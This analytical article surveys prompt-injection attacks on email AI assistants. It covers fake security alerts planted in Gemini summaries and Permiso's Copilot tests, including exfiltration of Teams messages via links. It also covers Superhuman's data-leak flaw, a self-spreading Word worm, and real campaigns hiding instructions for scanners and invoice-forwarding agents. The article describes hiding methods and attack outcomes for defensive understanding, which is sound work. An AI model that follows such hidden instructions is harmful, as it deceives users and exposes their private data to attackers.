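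Scanning the finished summary for telephone numbers, links and urgent security language would catch fake warnings that link redaction misses, but it would also flag much legitimate mail. A bank's fraud alert contains a telephone number and urgent language, and suppressing them would hide what the customer most needs to know. A narrower filter could flag only numbers that appear in the summary but not in the visible email. That would catch blurrylogic's fake warning without flagging the bank's alert, but the software would again have to determine which text the reader can see.

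Figueroa also proposed separating the AI's words from the source material on screen and letting users ask why a line is there. This would make the fake warning harder to mistake for one from Google. But a summary blends and rewords its sources, and a model that has just followed a hidden instruction may not reliably report where each sentence came from. For a single email, Google could avoid relying on the model by labelling the whole summary as based on the sender's text, but the label would clutter the screen and many people would soon stop reading it.

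The remaining proposal is to train users to treat summaries as information and not as security alerts. An employer can do this fairly cheaply, and a rule such as never calling a number given in a summary would defeat this attack. But most Gmail users have no employer to give them this training, and summaries save less time if users have to check each one against the original email.

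## The same attack on Microsoft Copilot and its use by criminals

Microsoft Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams, Word and Microsoft's other office software, would also add a stranger's false warning to a summary. Andi Ahmeti, a researcher at the security company Permiso, showed this in early 2026. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published on 12 March 2026, describes the tests and cites 0DIN's account of the Gemini flaw as a similar technique.

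### Three places to summarise an email

Copilot users can summarise an email with a button at the top of the message in Outlook, in a chat pane beside the message, or in Teams, Microsoft's program for workplace chat and meetings. Permiso tried all three. Its first email contained an obvious instruction to end the summary with a catchphrase from a superhero film, and Copilot refused to summarise it when Permiso used the Outlook button.

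Permiso then put the instruction into a longer email that read like ordinary business correspondence. The Outlook button's summaries became unpredictable. Some were normal, and others contained pieces of the injected text. The chat pane usually ignored the instruction or refused to follow it, though it complied in some email programs. Copilot in Teams complied most readily, writing a normal summary with the attacker's text at the end, as Gemini had. When Permiso replaced the catchphrase with an alert about a sign-in from an unknown device, Copilot reproduced that too, with a link where blurrylogic had used a telephone number.

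Permiso did not explain why the three differed. If Copilot refuses a user's request in Outlook, the user can ask again in Teams and get the false alert. The differences also suggest that blurrylogic's result with one Gmail feature may not hold for Gemini's other features.

Neither 0DIN nor Permiso published success rates or the number of attempts. But Permiso says Microsoft reproduced the behaviour, which is stronger support than the Gemini demonstration gets from a journalist having repeated it.

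### Microsoft's patch

Permiso reported the flaw to Microsoft on 23 January 2026. Microsoft reproduced it within five days, had begun releasing fixes by 17 February and finished on 11 March, 47 days after the report. Permiso says Microsoft published the flaw the next day as CVE-2026-26133, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and credited Ahmeti. Positive Technologies' database entry *PT-2026-24950* (2026) listed 29 affected products and, in May, still had no information about a fix. It was probably out of date, because GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) gives the first version of Copilot for Android without the flaw.

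Microsoft rated the flaw "Important" and exploitation "less likely", and knew of no attacks using it, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026). The flaw scored 7.1 out of 10 on the industry's standard scale, mostly because it could expose private data. A false alert that exposes nothing would score 4.3 on the same scale, which counts as medium. 0DIN also rated the Gemini flaw medium, so the two ratings are closer than they look.

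Google, which had dismissed a similar report from HiddenLayer in 2024, disclosed much less than Microsoft. It gave no public date for when it learned of blurrylogic's attack or for any fix. Gmail's summaries run on Google's servers, so most users would have no update to install, but they could at least learn from a dated notice whether the attack still works. The comparison with Microsoft is a little unfair to Google, because Permiso had shown a leak of private data as well as a false alert, and Google did respond to the location leak that Nassi and colleagues found.

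How much Microsoft fixed is also uncertain. According to Permiso, Microsoft traced the problem partly to how some email programs displayed content and handled links. Fixing that could keep a dangerous link out of the summary but still let Copilot repeat a false alert with a telephone number. Neither company appears to have published a retest.

### What the assistant can reach

Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, distinguishes assistants that can only mislead their users from those with permission to do more. Gemini's only part in blurrylogic's attack was to mislead the user.

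Copilot can search a user's Teams messages and files as well as the email on screen. In its last test, Permiso injected text instructing Copilot to use that ability. When asked only to summarise the email, Copilot replied that it would look up the user's last two Teams messages with a named colleague. In some tests, it then put recent internal messages into an attacker-supplied link and showed the link in the summary.

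A web address can contain text, and clicking it sends that text to whoever runs the site. After clicking an ordinary phishing link, a suspicious person can still close the page without typing a password, but clicking Permiso's link would itself hand over the messages. Permiso did not call this guaranteed data theft, because the result depends on what the user has permission to see and on whether the employer's software checks links. Permiso also did not report that any messages had reached an outside server.

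In another case, the victim did not have to click anything. The programmer Simon Willison described it in January 2026 in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*. A user of Superhuman, an email program with its own AI, asked for a summary of recent mail. One of the emails contained an injection that made the assistant send the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical ones, to an attacker's online form. Superhuman allowed its assistant's answers to load images from a Google address that also hosted Google Forms, so a request for an image could include text from the emails, which the form would store. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw.

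All three attacks began with a request for a summary. 0DIN's reassurance that each victim still has to act is true of a telephone number in a summary, but only weakly true of Copilot's link and not true at all of Superhuman. An employer can limit the damage without waiting for a model that never follows hidden instructions. Underhill (2026), in *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*, recommends restricting Copilot's access to Teams and stored files unless staff need it. This makes the assistant less useful, but an attacker who fools it gets only the email they wrote.

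### 0DIN's wider warnings

Figueroa presented the Gemini flaw as one case of a larger problem. He said the technique also applied to Google's other office products, which HiddenLayer's tests in Slides and Drive had already shown. Two of his other warnings were more speculative.

He warned that newsletters, customer databases and automatic support emails could carry hidden instructions, so a criminal who broke into one company's account could reach thousands of people. Delivery by such routes is realistic. In 2026 Microsoft tracked a phishing campaign that sent more than two million emails on its busiest days through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service whose good reputation makes its mail harder to block. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, described phishing emails sent from hijacked business accounts with a stolen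 customer-support conversation pasted underneath. Neither campaign is known to have carried a false warning for a reader's assistant to repeat. But a newsletter would be well suited to this, since people have more reason to ask for a summary of a long newsletter than of a stranger's short email.

Figueroa also predicted that hidden instructions would copy themselves from inbox to inbox. Security Boulevard's *Self-Replicating AI Malware is Here* (2024) reports that researchers had demonstrated the principle by March 2024, with prompts that made AI agents pass them on without the user clicking anything. Gmail's summary feature cannot spread instructions this way, because it shows text to one reader and sends nothing. A self-spreading attack needs an assistant that writes something other people's assistants will later read.

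Copilot in Word is such an assistant. *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) describes how Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a document as tiny white text. When someone used that document as a source for a new one, Copilot followed the instructions and copied them into the new file. *AI Worming through Word* (Willison, 2026) quotes Måløy's explanation that the instructions could then spread further without the original document. This is slower than the epidemic Figueroa had in mind, because a person has to reuse an infected document each time. But colleagues often reuse each other's documents, and they have less reason to distrust them than a stranger's email.

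Figueroa also wrongly claimed that such injections fall under Annex III of the "proposed" EU AI Act as a form of manipulation, and might bring the obligations that apply to high-risk systems. The Act had been law for almost a year. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, and its bans had applied since February 2025. Manipulation comes under Article 5, which prohibits certain practices outright. Article 5 already covered it in the April 2023 draft, which Taylor Wessing's *AI Act* (2023) reproduces. Annex III lists uses, such as border control, that are lawful but heavily regulated, and summarising email is not one of them. The two can overlap, since some uses of a high-risk system may also break Article 5, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in its guide *Prohibited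 practices*.

Article 5 probably does not cover the Gemini attack either. *Article 5* bans supplying or using an AI system that deploys subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" and so materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A stolen password might meet the harm condition, but it is unclear who would have broken the ban. Google supplied Gemini, but the deception was written by the attacker, who arguably did not use Gemini because the victim asked for the summary. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate, which somewhat supports a case against Google. Even so, it is hard to describe a flaw that Google did not want as "purposefully" manipulative.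 The attacker's conduct would ordinarily be fraud, whether or not the AI Act covers it.

### Hidden text for AI in real emails

In July 2025 Google knew of no real attack that used blurrylogic's method. Criminals were soon hiding text in their emails, mostly aimed at the AI that screens mail for threats. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* reported that a fake Booking.com invoice sent on 6 September 2025 contained text instructing any language model reading it to classify the email as harmless. TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* reported that a researcher had found similar text in a Gmail phishing email the month before, but was less sure of its purpose and said it might be meaningless filler or a false trail.

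Security scanners are a more obvious target than AI assistants. A criminal cannot know whether a particular recipient uses an assistant, but nearly every email has to pass a filter, and a blocked email never reaches a person or an assistant. In June 2026 Scholten and Filar, who work for the email security company Sublime Security, wrote that almost all the injections they had seen in real emails were attempts to make security tools judge the email harmless. According to *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* (Underhill, 2026), Barracuda, another email security company, counted more than a million phishing emails containing text intended to mislead AI filters.

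Sublime's finding should be read with care because the company uses the term "prompt injection" loosely. In May 2026 its researchers Bertiger and Wescott gave two examples of the common kind, and neither contained an instruction. One email hid the small print of a sportswear advertisement and the other hid a passage from a romance novel, apparently so that a scanner would take the message for a harmless newsletter. Spammers have long padded emails with innocent text in this way, and by the usual definition it is not prompt injection. Bertiger and Wescott put the widely reported kind, such as an order to ignore previous instructions, at less than 1 per cent, but did not specify whether this was a share of injections or of something else. They described attacks on AI agents that manage a mailbox as mostly proof of concept.

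In findings published in September 2026, Microsoft described a search of customers' email for hidden instructions to AI. Its researchers looked for a type of invisible character that AI security research had made well known as a way to hide prompts. The search flagged about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. One campaign offering business loans accounted for roughly 96 per cent of the flagged volume. In the sample Microsoft examined, criminals had used the characters to break up financial words that filters look for, much as the ZeroFont campaigns did in 2018. None of the characters in the sample hid instructions to an AI. More than 99 per cent of the messages also set off other defences.

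This shows how easily a count of suspicious characters can be mistaken for a count of AI attacks. Microsoft searched for only one hiding method, so its results don't show that attacks on assistants are rare. The search would have missed white text of size zero, which blurrylogic used.

Two reports in October 2026 described attacks more like the one on Gemini. On 7 October Barracuda described a phishing email with separate lures for the reader and the assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the details. The email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector address. The lure for the reader was a locked attachment with its password in the message, which makes it hard for a filter to inspect the contents. The hidden text was meant to make an assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent, so that a reader who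 had ignored it might go back to it. Barracuda also gave an example closer to blurrylogic's, an invoice email with a hidden instruction to add a false priority to the summary, telling the reader to change a supplier's payment details.

The second report came from Sublime, which on 22 October observed invoice fraud with a hidden instruction for email agents. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes invoices for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a cybersecurity company. The senders posed as the founders or chief executives of the companies they targeted, invented earlier replies, and offered a short-lived discount. Most recipients were financial controllers. The hidden text told an agent to forward the email and its invoice to what looked like the accounts department's address at the recipient's company. An invoice forwarded from the controller's mailbox could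 easily look as if the controller had approved it.

As far as is known, neither report established that the hidden text worked. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign it reported was, and neither Mascellino nor Arntz, who also covered it, mentions a victim or an assistant that followed the hidden instructions. Trent does not give the number of emails or any losses for the invoice fraud. When Sublime tried the email on several models, some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some recognised the injection and advised reporting the message. None of these results was the forwarded invoice the criminals wanted.

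Even a successful theft would be hard to attribute to the hidden text, because the visible part of both emails was a complete fraud on its own. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of more than a million emails in which criminals impersonated chief executives and used a forged email thread and a fake invoice to press accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000. Criminals who already send such emails can add an instruction for an AI agent with almost no effort, so its presence is weak evidence that it works.

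Barracuda, Sublime and Microsoft all sell email security, and gain when customers worry about a new kind of attack. Sublime Security's sales page, *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, links to the company's 26 October report on the invoice fraud. Five days before that report, Sublime published a post about stopping injections so that companies could safely use AI agents for email. This commercial interest is a reason to want numbers, though not to think the emails were invented. Bertiger and Wescott's remark in May that attacks on mailbox agents were mostly proof of concept deserves more trust in this respect, since it gave customers less reason to buy protection.

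Researchers have counted injections on the web, but no comparable count exists for email. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. Many were not attempts at fraud. Website owners used them to keep AI programs from copying their content or to detect automated visitors, and other people used them to improve their reputations. The researchers also tested injections on 13 models summarising web pages. The models complied in at most 8 per cent of trials when they received plain text, and in about 1 per cent or less when the page's structure was preserved. The search relied on known phrases, so it would have missed injections with unfamiliar wording, which could include false password alerts.
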